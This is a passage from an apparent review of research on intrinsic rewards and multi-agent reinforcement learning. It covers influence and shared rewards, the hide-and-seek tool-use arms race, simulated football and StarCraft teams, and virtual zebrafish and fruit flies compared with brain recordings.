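*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with agents that choose actions by predicting their outcomes. Cooperation depended mainly on a number that sets how much an agent values its opponent's welfare. Learning to predict the opponent helped a little when that number was close to the point where cooperation begins, but it was no substitute for valuing the opponent's welfare. In both studies, the researchers built in the agents' concern for others, which was separate from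 their knowledge of others' needs.

### Changing what others do

A reward for influence includes other agents without including their welfare. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an ordinary reward for collecting apples plus an extra reward for affecting what the others did. To calculate the extra reward, the program asks how another agent's choice would have differed if the first agent had acted otherwise. For agent *k*'s influence on agent *j*, it is

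*c* = *D*KL [ *p*(*a*ⱼ | *a*ₖ, *s*) ‖ *p*(*a*ⱼ | *s*) ]

where *p*(*a*ⱼ | *a*ₖ, *s*) gives the probabilities of *j*'s actions after what *k* actually did, *p*(*a*ⱼ | *s*) gives the average over everything *k* might have done, and *D*KL measures how different the two are. Suppose *j* would turn left half the time on average, but turns left 90 per cent of the time after *k* steps forward. The reward is then about 0.53 bits. If *j* takes no notice of *k*, it is zero. Averaged over many steps, this is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so Jaques and colleagues describe it as a social form of empowerment.

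They tested it in two five-player games in which selfish behaviour harms the group. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and an agent earns nothing for going off to clean it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. The table shows the group's total score. Inequity aversion, from an earlier study, penalises an agent for earning more or less than the others.

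| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No social reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three forms of influence beat agents with no social reward, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found for each method. They also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor inflates the other agents' scores.

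In one Cleanup run, an agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so the other agents could treat its movement as a sign of apples beyond their own view. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees. The reward had no term for signalling, so the agent learned to signal. But they found this example by looking through high-scoring runs. In the best Cleanup settings for this kind of influence, the influenced agents were also rewarded for being influenced, which gave them a reason to react to the signal apart from the apples.

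In a simpler test, one agent was trapped in a box, and the other could open the box or eat the plentiful apples outside. Agents with the influence reward opened the box in 88 per cent of trials, while agents without it never did. A trapped agent has few ways to react to anything, so releasing it was the most influential action available and need not be a sign of kindness. An agent might gain as much influence by blocking a companion's path to the apples. The researchers accept that influence need not be cooperative, and a version of the game with both options would show which one the agents choose.

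Influence through messages is harder to abuse. In this version, each agent could send one of a few symbols at every step, and the influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose the symbols. Listeners acted only to collect apples and could ignore the messages, so a speaker had to send useful information to influence them. Consistent with this, agents that were more open to influence tended to collect more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

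This protection disappears if the listener has a similar motive. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two agents can raise their own empowerment by exchanging arbitrary messages, without ever doing anything useful together. If there are eight messages and the partner reliably answers each one differently, the sender gains three bits of empowerment from the exchange alone.

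The version in which each agent models the others has a different weakness as evidence of social behaviour. An agent gets the influence reward only when the other agent is in view, because its predictions are poor otherwise. Jaques and colleagues note that this could encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people also seek company. It may be reasonable, but if these agents formed a group, the grouping would have to be counted as built in.

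### Sharing the reward

The most direct way to make agents cooperate is to reward them for one another's success. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, compared this with curiosity and influence in the same two games. Their self-supervised agents had to rely on what they could see. Other agents had information an animal would lack, such as their companions' rewards or a shared network.

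The agents with access to rewards each had a social value orientation, an angle that sets the target ratio between the others' average earnings and the agent's own. At 45 degrees the target is equal earnings. At 75 degrees the target is for the others to earn about 3.7 times as much as the agent on average, and at 15 degrees it is the reverse. The penalty grows as the actual ratio moves further from the target.

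In Cleanup, groups with shared information did better than all the self-supervised ones. The best group had a mixture of angles averaging about 75 degrees. Curiosity and influence performed about equally, and only slightly better than no intrinsic reward. This is evidence against the idea that a social motive needs social content, but it is weak because neither motive helped much. In Harvest, most methods performed about equally, and agents that shared a network did worst.

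Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, while Jaques and colleagues took at least 20 million to bring the influence reward up to full strength, so influence might catch up with longer training. Shared information also had a drawback. The best angles depended on the game, so someone has to know the game well enough to choose the angle, or try many and keep the best. In Harvest, the best mixed group averaged 15 degrees, which is hard to call altruism.

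Agents can be expected to work for others when their reward includes the others' earnings, but who does which job is less predictable. In the most successful Cleanup group, three agents mainly cleaned and two mainly ate. The curious group split the same way, but its members were less specialised and less good at their jobs. No reward specified these roles, so the division of labour is more plausibly emergent than the willingness to cooperate.

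Rewarding agents for the success of others can also produce very unfair results. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on the group's total earnings in Cleanup, and in every solution that scored above 20 points, at least one agent earned zero or less. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found the same pattern with a reward for the others' average success. The group collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

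Mohamed and colleagues also removed the need for agents to see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses what it sees happen to the others to estimate what it would have received in their place. With inequity aversion and an estimate of future reward added, every agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The total was only about 12 per cent lower. The estimate of future reward matters because an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off, although apples are about to grow for it.

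With this method, the agents learn how well others are doing, as Yoshida and Man's agents did from expressions. This makes their knowledge more realistic, but the researchers still decide that the agents should care. The method also failed when inequity-averse agents could see only part of the map, because the estimates of future earnings misled them.

### Whether evolution could have supplied the term

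Researchers who add a social term to the reward can reply that animals, too, are born with some tendencies. If evolution made a monkey feel some of its neighbour's hunger, a model of the monkey should include that feeling, and it's no criticism that sharing follows from it. The same reply defends the learning window in the rearing experiments. The reply is good when separate evidence supports what was built in. Young zebrafish, for example, have neurons that respond to fish-like movement before they begin to shoal, but no comparable evidence supports a weight of exactly 0.5 on a partner's hunger.

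Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested whether evolution would produce such a reward term in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Their agents played Cleanup and Harvest with an extra reward, which a tiny network computed from how well each player had been doing. The program mutated the network's weights and copied the more successful ones, while each agent learned its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

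When each agent had its own reward network and met partners at random, selection favoured selfish agents. Scores stayed at about zero in Cleanup, no better than without the extra reward, and improved only moderately in Harvest. Cooperation evolved when the program matched cooperative agents with one another. It also evolved with random partners when all five players used the same reward network and the program selected networks by the group's total score. Those groups did about as well as groups with a hand-written aversion to inequity.

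Evolution can produce a social reward, but only under some conditions, and the researchers chose those conditions. Selecting networks by the group's total comes close to selecting for cooperation directly, and matching agents by how much they clean requires someone to track their cleaning. Wang and colleagues have moved the built-in structure from the reward to the selection process. This is still progress, because biologists can study which others an animal meets and how closely related they are, whereas a weight inside a reward function is very hard to observe.

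The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to find others' success rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need a more complicated mixture, perhaps to restrain agents that took too much. If social motives depend this much on the problem a species faced, there may be no general social term for researchers to borrow. The capuchins' sharing doesn't show what motivates them either. A monkey might pass food because its neighbour's hunger bothers it, because the neighbour has shared before, or because it expects something back. Yoshida and Man's model fits the first explanation, and it predicts that a monkey would keep feeding a hungry neighbour that could never return the favour.

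## Tool use and teamwork learned through competition

The players of Cleanup and Harvest competed for apples, but nobody earned anything just because another player failed. When two sides have opposite rewards, every improvement by one side creates a new problem for the other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) built a hide-and-seek game on this principle in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Their agents learned to build forts, climb ramps and ride on boxes, although the reward depended almost entirely on who could see whom. The study is also the main evidence against the view that curiosity alone leads to complex skills, because the researchers trained curiosity-driven agents with the same kinds of object and saw no behaviour as elaborate.

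### The game

Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps, in an area with randomly placed walls and rooms. A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, during which the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. At each later step, each hider gains a point and each seeker loses one if all the hiders are out of sight. If the seekers can see any hider, the rewards are reversed.

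An agent can move, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agents learn through PPO and self-play. Copies of one network control both sides, so the agents always face opponents at about their own level.

A hider that locks a box at the first step gets no benefit from it for 96 steps. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, which gives a reward that far away about 83 per cent of its full weight. The 0.99 used for the virtual chicks would give it 38 per cent.

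### Six stages of an arms race

| Games played, roughly | New strategy | What it changes for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run | Hiders need somewhere the seekers cannot see |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a fort | Chasing no longer works |
| 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | A fort is safe only if the seekers have no ramp |
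| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | Seekers cannot bring a ramp to the fort |
| 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" to the fort | Any unlocked box is now a threat |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Seekers have nothing left to move |

Baker and colleagues call such a sequence an autocurriculum, because the competitors keep setting one another new tasks. A ramp is of little use to a seeker until the hiders have walls around them. A seeker that then gets over a wall can gain reward instead of losing it, and PPO makes the actions that led to this more likely. But a seeker must first happen to grab a ramp, drag it to the right wall and climb it. This is probably why 75 million games passed between the first forts and the use of ramps.

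The researchers had expected the arms race to end when the hiders locked the ramps away, so box surfing surprised them. In a variant of the game, the hiders lost points whenever the seekers collected food. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

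Reward is a poor measure of this progress. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many they locked.

They also report that teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 per cent more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider did, which they take as a sign that hiders divide the work. But two hiders that ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. Showing that a hider's choice of box depends on its partner's would be stronger evidence of teamwork.

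### What the designers supplied

The hide-and-seek agents had to learn which object to take, where to put it and when, but they did not have to learn to see or hold it. The program gave them the position, velocity and size of every object in view, along with readings from 30 distance sensors. A single command attached an object to an agent, and another made the object immovable. An animal that uses tools has to perceive objects and grip them without this help.

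The designers also ruled out a simpler way to win. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the world had no edge, and the hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Baker and colleagues then enclosed the area and took 10 points from any agent that went too far outside it. Forts became worth building partly because the hiders could no longer flee, although the penalty was not based on forts.

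The walls also affected how many stages the agents reached. With randomly placed walls, even one hider against one seeker went through all six stages. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four stages, but one hider against one seeker reached only two, with hiders running away while carrying boxes as shields.

PPO's value function, which is used only during training, received information about the whole area, including what the walls hid from the agents. When the researchers restricted it to what each agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond using ramps.

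Box surfing is possible because an agent can push itself along even when it is not touching the ground. If an agent stands on a box and grabs it, the box moves with the agent. A person standing on a crate cannot do this without pushing against something else. The hiders found a different flaw, in how the simulator handles contact. They could force a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

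The designers made surfing possible by accident, but the seekers still had to discover it. They got no specific reward for fetching a box, taking it to a locked ramp, climbing on and steering, and the designers had not thought of the sequence. Surfing is therefore better evidence of learning than fort building, for which the lock command is an obvious aid.

### Competition against curiosity

For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents on count-based curiosity, which rewards rarely visited states. The reward is

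*r* = 0.1/√*N*

where *N* is the number of times the program has recorded the state. A first visit earns 0.1 and a hundredth visit 0.01. The result depended on what counted as a state. When it was only the positions of the boxes, a single agent moved boxes about consistently. When it also included their rotation and velocity, or everything that one to three agents could observe, the boxes moved much less. RND did slightly better than counting with the full observations.

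The first version builds in an incentive to move boxes, because an agent can reach a new state only by moving one. The later versions have so many states that an agent can find plenty of new ones by nudging a box, and it gains little by carrying the box across the room. The program sorts each quantity into 30 bins, so one box's position on a plane has 900 possible values. Adding an angle and two velocities raises the number to 24.3 million.

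This supports the researchers' argument that curiosity scales badly unless someone selects the interesting quantities by hand. With competition, nobody had to select them, because a box's position mattered to the agents as soon as it affected who could see whom. Dharna and colleagues describe a case like the noisy television, in which an agent rewarded for new screens in the video game Pokémon Red stopped near animated flowers and water. Its designer, Peter Whidden, fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

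The simplicity of Whidden's fix is a point in favour of curiosity. The comparison by Baker and colleagues also has limits. They measured how far agents and boxes moved, but a hider in a well-locked fort moves nothing. They tested counting and RND, but not disagreement or learning progress. Other curious agents have learned to gather objects and lift cubes. Finally, the two groups differed in more than their rewards, because only the hide-and-seek agents had opponents that kept creating new obstacles.

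The results are therefore stronger evidence against simple novelty rewards in a world full of objects than against curiosity in general. A fairer test would add a curiosity reward to hide-and-seek and see whether the agents reached the later stages sooner. If they did, curiosity would complement competition by helping agents solve the problems their opponents create.

### Whether the skills transfer

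An agent that has learned to build forts might learn other building tasks quickly. Baker and colleagues tested this on five new tasks, comparing agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained with count-based curiosity and agents starting from scratch.

| Task | Result for agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
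| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have disappeared behind walls | Slightly worse than curious agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | No better in the end than starting from scratch, and slightly slower to learn |

The last row is the most surprising, since hiders build shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network mixes its skills in a way that further training cannot easily separate, so the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving the world but not about building. Tests of networks saved at each stage fit this explanation. On the task of returning to the start, the sixth-stage network did 20 per cent better than the first-stage network. On the two building tasks, the first-stage network, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did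 about as well as the later ones.

The small differences weaken the case that competition produces general skills. They are not evidence against the arms race itself, since an agent can be very good at one game without being able to use its skills elsewhere.

### Football with more built in

Hide-and-seek agents are spheres that move on command. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained two-a-side teams with humanoid bodies that can move in 56 ways. The study, which *Science Robotics* published in 2022, used much more built-in structure, in three stages of training:

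1. A network learned to imitate an hour and 45 minutes of recorded human movement. It turns a list of 60 numbers into coordinated movements of the whole body, and in later stages the players chose only those numbers. As Google DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* explains, an earlier agent that learned without such guidance crossed obstacle courses with movements too strange to be practical for robots.
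2. Separate players practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant target.
3. Populations of 16 players competed in matches. They received rewards for goals, for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal, and a penalty for moving in ways unlike the drills. From time to time, the program replaced the weakest player with a copy of another and altered its settings, including the weight of each reward.

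During the first day of match training, the players learned to run and get up after falls, and both teammates crowded round the ball. Later they spread out. By the end, they scored over 85 per cent on the researchers' measure of divided labour, meaning that usually only one teammate was within two metres of the ball. About 6 per cent of touches were passes, and about 40 per cent of those travelled more than ten metres. In a staged situation with a teammate on one wing, the player with the ball kicked towards that side 60 per cent of the time, a real but modest sign of cooperation, since 50 per cent would mean no preference.

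When the researchers retrained the players without the drills, players in two of three runs rolled along the floor. Those in the third could run, but fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. When the researchers kept the drills but rewarded only goals, players scored but could not get up after falling. So competition alone did not produce good footballers, at least with this amount of training.

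The players received no reward for passing or spreading out, and adding such rewards made the teams worse overall. Liu and colleagues conclude that teamwork came from the pressure to win. This is plausible, but a player that has practised kicking to a target already has most of the skills needed to pass. A chart in the paper labels one reward "closest-velocity-to-ball". If only the teammate nearest the ball received it, the other had less reason to chase the ball. Retraining the players without the target drill, and then with both teammates rewarded for running to the ball, would show how much of the teamwork depends on the drill and on who receives that reward.

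### Teams that receive only a goal

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) replaces shaped rewards with a desired outcome for each team. In simulated battles based on the game StarCraft, that outcome is a total enemy health of zero. Each agent acts on what it can observe, using a network it shares with its teammates.

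The method learns which actions tend to lead to which outcomes. One network, φ, turns an observation *o* and an action *a* into a list of numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for an outcome *g*. The score of an action is

*f*(*o*, *a*, *g*) = −‖φ(*o*, *a*) − ψ(*g*)‖

Training moves each action's list of numbers closer to the lists for outcomes that later followed it, and away from the lists for randomly chosen outcomes. The agents then favour actions that score well for the goal. If a team loses after reducing the enemy's health from 100 to 60, the program still treats the game as a successful example of reaching 60. The networks can then extrapolate towards zero health before the team has ever won.

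In five standard battles, the goal-reaching method's best average win rates ranged from 84 to 100 per cent. The better of two PPO methods, rewarded only for winning, reached 36 per cent in one battle and zero in the other four. Adding random variation to its actions or its network produced no wins in the battle where the researchers tried it. The goal-reaching method's advantage was smaller when units and positions varied at random. PPO did better on average with five agents but worse with ten.

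Nimonkar and colleagues say that the teams explored useful tactics before their first win. At first the agents fled to the edge of the map, later they stood and fired, and eventually they concentrated their fire on one enemy. The researchers observed this order in one kind of battle. In a separate comparison, the method's average win rate was 8 per cent after a million steps, so some teams may have won before they had explored much.

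The method did even better when the researchers replaced total enemy health with the agents' full observations as the goal, setting the enemies' health to zero and copying the other values from an earlier game. Total enemy health seems like a strong hint because it shows how much damage the agents have done in every battle, but the method doesn't need someone to single it out. It does still need an example of what success looks like.

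The evidence that teammates specialise is weaker. Win rates fell when the researchers hid each unit's type from the network, to zero in one battle. But the network had always had this information during training, so it may have done worse simply because the input was unfamiliar. Training new teams without the information would be a better test.

The researchers also treated the legs of a four-legged robot as four cooperating agents. The robot spent an average of 271 of 1,000 steps at its destination, compared with 235 under a single controller. That difference is about the size of the variation between runs, although the robot learned faster with four agents.

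### Sharing an open world

Unlike StarCraft teammates, who share a goal, the four agents in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) have separate goals. They gather materials, make tools and fight monsters in a world modelled on Minecraft. An agent gets a point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in a game, with a small adjustment for changes in its health.

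More than 90 per cent of the time, agents that needed a crafting table used one that another agent had built, compared with about 75 per cent if they had chosen tables at random. This is probably because an agent that finds a table has no need to build one, and a second table of its own would earn no further points. Ye and colleagues suggest that agents may favour other agents' tools, perhaps unintentionally, but the agents' observations do not include who built a table, so they cannot prefer one for that reason. Sharing tables is a side effect of living in the same world, and it may explain why the groups reached difficult achievements more often than agents living alone.

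The agents did not appear to learn by watching. Beginners that could see a trained expert averaged 14.4 achievements, compared with 15.4 for those that could not. This is a poor test because the expert averaged only 15.8, so copying it perfectly would have gained a beginner 0.4 of an achievement, far less than the variation in the scores. Beginners would have more to learn from the expert if the training period were shorter, or if the world were hard enough that they fell well behind.

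Agents earned fewer achievements when all four shared one reward, probably because this made it harder for each agent to learn which of its own actions had helped. They also earned fewer when they could attack one another, gaining a point for each attack and losing half a point for being hit. An agent can repeat an attack for another point but is rewarded only once for each achievement, so the attack reward draws effort away from making tools. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, competition encourages tool use because teams win by making and moving things.

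*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents that already had broad knowledge from pretraining. One hider and one seeker each saw only computer-generated images from their own viewpoint and acted by writing short programs. After every five games, they added notes on what had worked and what had failed. Hiders built shelters within 20 games and seekers used ramps within 50, compared with 25 million and 100 million games in 2019.

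The researchers say that these figures do not measure how efficiently the two systems learn, since their agents already knew about objects and tools. The agents may even have read about the original experiment. They had to learn how to carry out a plan, for example by moving a ramp closer to the wall after a jump fell short. A harder test would use a world with unfamiliar physical rules, where knowing what a ramp is for would not help.

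## Comparisons with recordings from animal brains

People readily see purpose in things that move, and they use words like "teamwork", "play" and "giving up" to describe agents they have watched. Brain recordings provide a check that depends less on the observer. If researchers train an agent without data from any animal, and its network activity rises and falls as an animal's brain activity does, the resemblance is harder to attribute to the observer's interpretation. A group at Carnegie Mellon University has made this comparison for a virtual zebrafish and a virtual fruit fly with intrinsic rewards. Both act alone, so the results are evidence about motives and bodies, not about shoaling or other social behaviour.

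In Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI*, Aran Nayebi, a senior researcher on both studies, contrasts this approach with earlier virtual rodents. Those rodents learned to copy the movements of real rodents on video. They may help explain how a brain controls a body, but because their behaviour is built in, they cannot show what would make an animal behave that way.

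Hadi (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, reports a talk by the zebrafish study's first author and describes the "NeuroAI Turing test" that Nayebi and colleagues have proposed. To pass, a model must match both an animal's behaviour and its internal activity, because either match alone can mislead. Matching an animal's behaviour is already difficult. Kauvar et al. (2023), in *Neurobehavior of Exploring AI Agents*, found that a leading intrinsically motivated agent explored a labyrinth far less efficiently than mice did. They also found patterns in the agent's network that tracked its distance from an object, so an agent can have a sensible-looking internal signal and still explore badly.

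### Zebrafish that stop swimming

The zebrafish study builds on an experiment that Yu Mu and colleagues published in 2019. They held young zebrafish still by the head above a pattern of drifting stripes, which looks to the fish like a current carrying it backwards. Normally, when the fish moved its tail, the stripes shifted as if it were swimming forward. When the researchers cut this link, the fish swam without seeing any progress and after a while gave up. Later it tried again and gave up again. Biologists call this futility-induced passivity.

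Because young zebrafish are transparent, Mu and colleagues could record from the whole brain while this happened. Neurons that release noradrenaline signalled each failed attempt. In response, calcium slowly built up in astrocytes, which belong to the glia, the brain's main class of cells besides neurons. When the calcium reached a critical level, it activated other neurons that suppressed swimming. Mu and colleagues also interfered with the astrocytes and showed that the fish do not reliably give up without them.

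Keller and colleagues built a virtual fish from six segments and five joints, with a camera and sensors for the joints' positions and speeds. They trained it with PPO in a copy of the experiment, where its head was fixed and its swimming could not affect the stripes. They wanted to know which intrinsic reward would make the fish alternate between effort and rest.

### A reward based on violated expectations

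Their own reward, 3M-Progress (short for Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress), needs two world models. The agent learns one of them while swimming freely, and the researchers then freeze it. It learns the other in the experiment, where swimming changes nothing. The mismatch, ε, is the squared distance between their predictions:

εₜ = ‖new predictionₜ − old predictionₜ‖²

While the fish rests, both models predict that the stripes will drift past, and the mismatch is small. While it swims, the frozen model predicts that the view will change as it does in open water and the new model does not, so the mismatch is large. The reward is the difference, in either direction, between the current mismatch and a running average of it, *m*:

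*r*ₜ = | *m*ₜ − εₜ |

Suppose the mismatch is 1 during swimming and 0 during rest, and the average keeps 99 per cent of its old value at each step. (The printed formula applies the 0.99 to the newest value, but that would leave almost no averaging, and the paper describes a slow average.) After a long rest the average is 0, so the first step of swimming gives a reward of 0.99. After 69 steps of swimming the average is about 0.5 and the reward has fallen to 0.5, and from then on stopping gives more reward than continuing. Once the fish stops, its average falls and swimming gradually becomes worthwhile again, whereas a fish that swam or rested forever would end up with no reward.

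In this simplified case, a fish that switched between swimming and resting at every step after reaching an average of 0.5 would earn more than one that did each in long bouts. The reward therefore explains the alternation better than the length of each bout. The body, the network and the effort penalty used in all the experiments may all affect the timing.

Standard curiosity rewards did not produce lasting alternation between swimming and rest. Keller and colleagues tested prediction error with the ICM, RND, disagreement and learning progress. Agents with these rewards tried various strategies early in training, but each eventually settled on constant swimming or constant rest. Agents with 3M-Progress were switching reliably between the two within 10 million steps. The researchers attribute the difference to the fading of the standard rewards, which 3M-Progress avoids because one of its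 two models never changes.

Hadi describes another failure of prediction error from Keller's talk. A swimming agent never approached a nearby ball and just twitched its joints, because the twitching already produced enough prediction error. A complicated body can apparently keep a curious agent occupied with its own movements, whereas the agents in Haber's experiments moved on from their own motion to objects.

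### Matching cells to units

Keller and colleagues compared their agents with recordings of about 300,000 cells in fish brains, including 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes. They matched each cell to the single unit in the agent's network whose activity correlated with it most strongly around the moments when the fish or agent gave up. This is stricter than the common method of predicting each cell from a weighted mixture of many units, because a mixture can fit patterns that no single unit shows.

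One fish's activity predicted another's almost perfectly, which sets the highest score a model could be expected to reach. Keller's 3M-Progress agent, which learned its policy, nearly reached that score and predicted the recordings better than every alternative, including an agent with random weights, an agent rewarded only for saving energy and a hand-built controller based on Mu and colleagues' explanation. That controller adds up evidence of failure and stops swimming when the total reaches a threshold.

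The number of cells makes the match sound more impressive than it is. According to Hadi, two shared patterns of activity account for nearly all the variation in the recordings. In the agent, one pattern is high during swimming and low during rest, like the activity of the noradrenaline neurons, and the other rises before the agent gives up, like that of the astrocytes. A model that reproduces these two smooth patterns will therefore match most of the 300,000 cells. Keller agreed in his talk that this made the score easier to reach, but he expected the ranking of the models to hold in animals with more complex activity.

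An agent with the ICM predicted about 60 per cent of the variation between cells and moments even though it never learned to alternate. The behavioural comparison rules it out as a decent model of a zebrafish, which that score alone might not have done. However, the behavioural comparison tests the shape of a transition but not its duration, because it lines up 20 seconds of a fish's swimming with 20 steps of the agent's.

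### How much the frozen model supplies

The published version of the zebrafish study, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, says that the agent predicts brain data without any behavioural or neural training data. This is true, since the researchers used no recordings in training, but they designed the reward with zebrafish in mind. Mu and colleagues had already found a failure signal that slowly accumulates, and 3M-Progress similarly uses a mismatch and a slow average of it.

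Part of the internal match follows from this design, because the agent's value function can predict future reward well only if the network tracks both quantities. Keller and colleagues likewise say that learning the value function in principle requires units that behave like the noradrenaline neurons and the astrocytes. Finding such units therefore confirms that the agent learned to predict its reward, but it is weaker evidence that a real fish computes this particular reward.

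The frozen model is also the product of earlier training, in which an agent learned to swim to a target for an extrinsic reward. The paper describes this training in its appendix, although the university's article says that the virtual fish behaved like a real one "without any prior training". The researchers designed the task so that the agent could rest once it arrived, which gave the world model experience of both activity and rest. They argue that only this experience matters, whatever motivated the swimming. That is reasonable for the frozen model's predictions, but the reward determined which experiences the model learned from, and the researchers chose that reward with rest in mind.

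It is quite plausible that zebrafish have a fixed expectation that swimming moves the world. Hadi asked whether the earlier training represented a fish's development or evolution, since much of a zebrafish's swimming seems to be genetically determined. Keller replied that the theory requires only that the fish has such an expectation, wherever it came from. Raising young fish in a virtual world where each tail beat moves the scene half as far as usual could help identify its origin. If the fish learn the expectation from experience, they should later perceive normal feedback as a mismatch. If it is inborn, their upbringing should make little difference.

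Another useful control would leave out the frozen model and reward an agent for any departure from its own recent average effort. This agent would also alternate between swimming and resting. If it matched the recordings as well as the 3M-Progress agent does, the alternation would explain the match without the violated expectation. A worse match would make the case for 3M-Progress much stronger.

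### Twenty rewards in one fruit fly

In a second paper with the main title *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) compared many more rewards and specified none of them with the animal in mind. They used recordings that Brezovec and colleagues had released from nine fruit flies, each walking on a floating ball in the dark for 30 minutes with its head fixed. Nothing prompted the flies to turn, but a difference in activity between the two sides of a brain region called the inferior posterior slope weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

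The virtual fly has a detailed body, compound eyes, a sense of smell and a sense of its own joints. Ten times a second, its policy chooses one of seven movements: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. Fixed controllers carry out the choice. The walking controller uses a step recorded from a real fly for each leg, and grooming is a 0.35-second recording played in a loop. The study therefore concerns the order in which an agent uses movements it already has, and cannot show that an intrinsic reward leads to walking or grooming.

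Kutscher and colleagues trained one agent with each of 20 intrinsic rewards. Seven were forms of curiosity, three favoured a wide variety of sensory states, and ten, including four versions of empowerment, favoured competence. Every agent made 50 million decisions in arenas with obstacles and smells. They then froze the networks, blanked out sight and smell to match the real experiment, and put each agent on a virtual ball for nine 30-minute sessions.

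The reward that did best was DIAYN, whose name comes from the title of the paper that introduced it, *Diversity Is All You Need*. It trains one network to behave in many distinguishable ways, called skills. At the start of each training episode, the program picks a number from 1 to 50 and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, does not see the number and has to guess it from what the fly senses. If *q* is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number, the reward is

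*r* = log *q* + log 50

A discriminator that guesses blindly gives each skill number a probability of 1/50, and the reward is zero. If it gives the correct number a probability of 0.5, the reward is log 25, or about 3.2. The policy can therefore get a higher reward by doing something under skill 7 that it doesn't do under skill 8, such as circling to the left. The formula doesn't favour any particular behaviour. PPO's small bonus for varied actions discourages each skill from becoming a single repeated movement.

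### Predicting a turn before it happens

To test for signs of a coming turn, the researchers trained a decoder, a simple statistical program that predicts the turn's direction from average activity 15 to 8 seconds beforehand. Its score is the average of its accuracy on left turns and on right turns, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. They also trained decoders on the fly's speed and rotation in the same period, and on the raw readings from the virtual fly's joints and body.

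The table includes some of the agents that turned both ways. NGU (Never Give Up) combines RND with a bonus for states that are new within the current episode. APT rewards sensory states unlike those in the agent's memory. CSF is another method for learning skills. The last row shows a network built for DIAYN but left with random weights.

| Animal or agent | Turns per minute | From internal activity | From recent movement | From raw body sense |
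|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | about 14 | 66.5% | 60.5% | – |
| DIAYN | 6.2 | 82.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| NGU | 0.7 | 65.4% | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Learning progress | 39.3 | 60.3% | 72.4% | 50.8% |
| CSF | 7.8 | 52.7% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| APT | 2.9 | 51.6% | 53.4% | 50.5% |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 1.4 | 53.9% | 52.3% | 54.5% |

Nine of the 20 agents either never turned or turned in only one direction, so the researchers could not score them. One agent rewarded for gains in empowerment turned right about eight times a second for four and a half hours. Among the agents they could score, only DIAYN and NGU came close to the flies or exceeded them on both internal activity and recent movement.

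Kutscher and colleagues prefer DIAYN because its internal score divided by its movement score is 1.10, the same as for the flies, while NGU's ratio is 0.99. This ratio is an odd basis for comparison, because guessing alone would score 50 per cent. After subtracting 50 percentage points from each score, the flies' internal score is about 1.6 times their movement score, and DIAYN's is 1.3 times. In both the flies and DIAYN, internal activity still predicts turns somewhat better than recent movement does.

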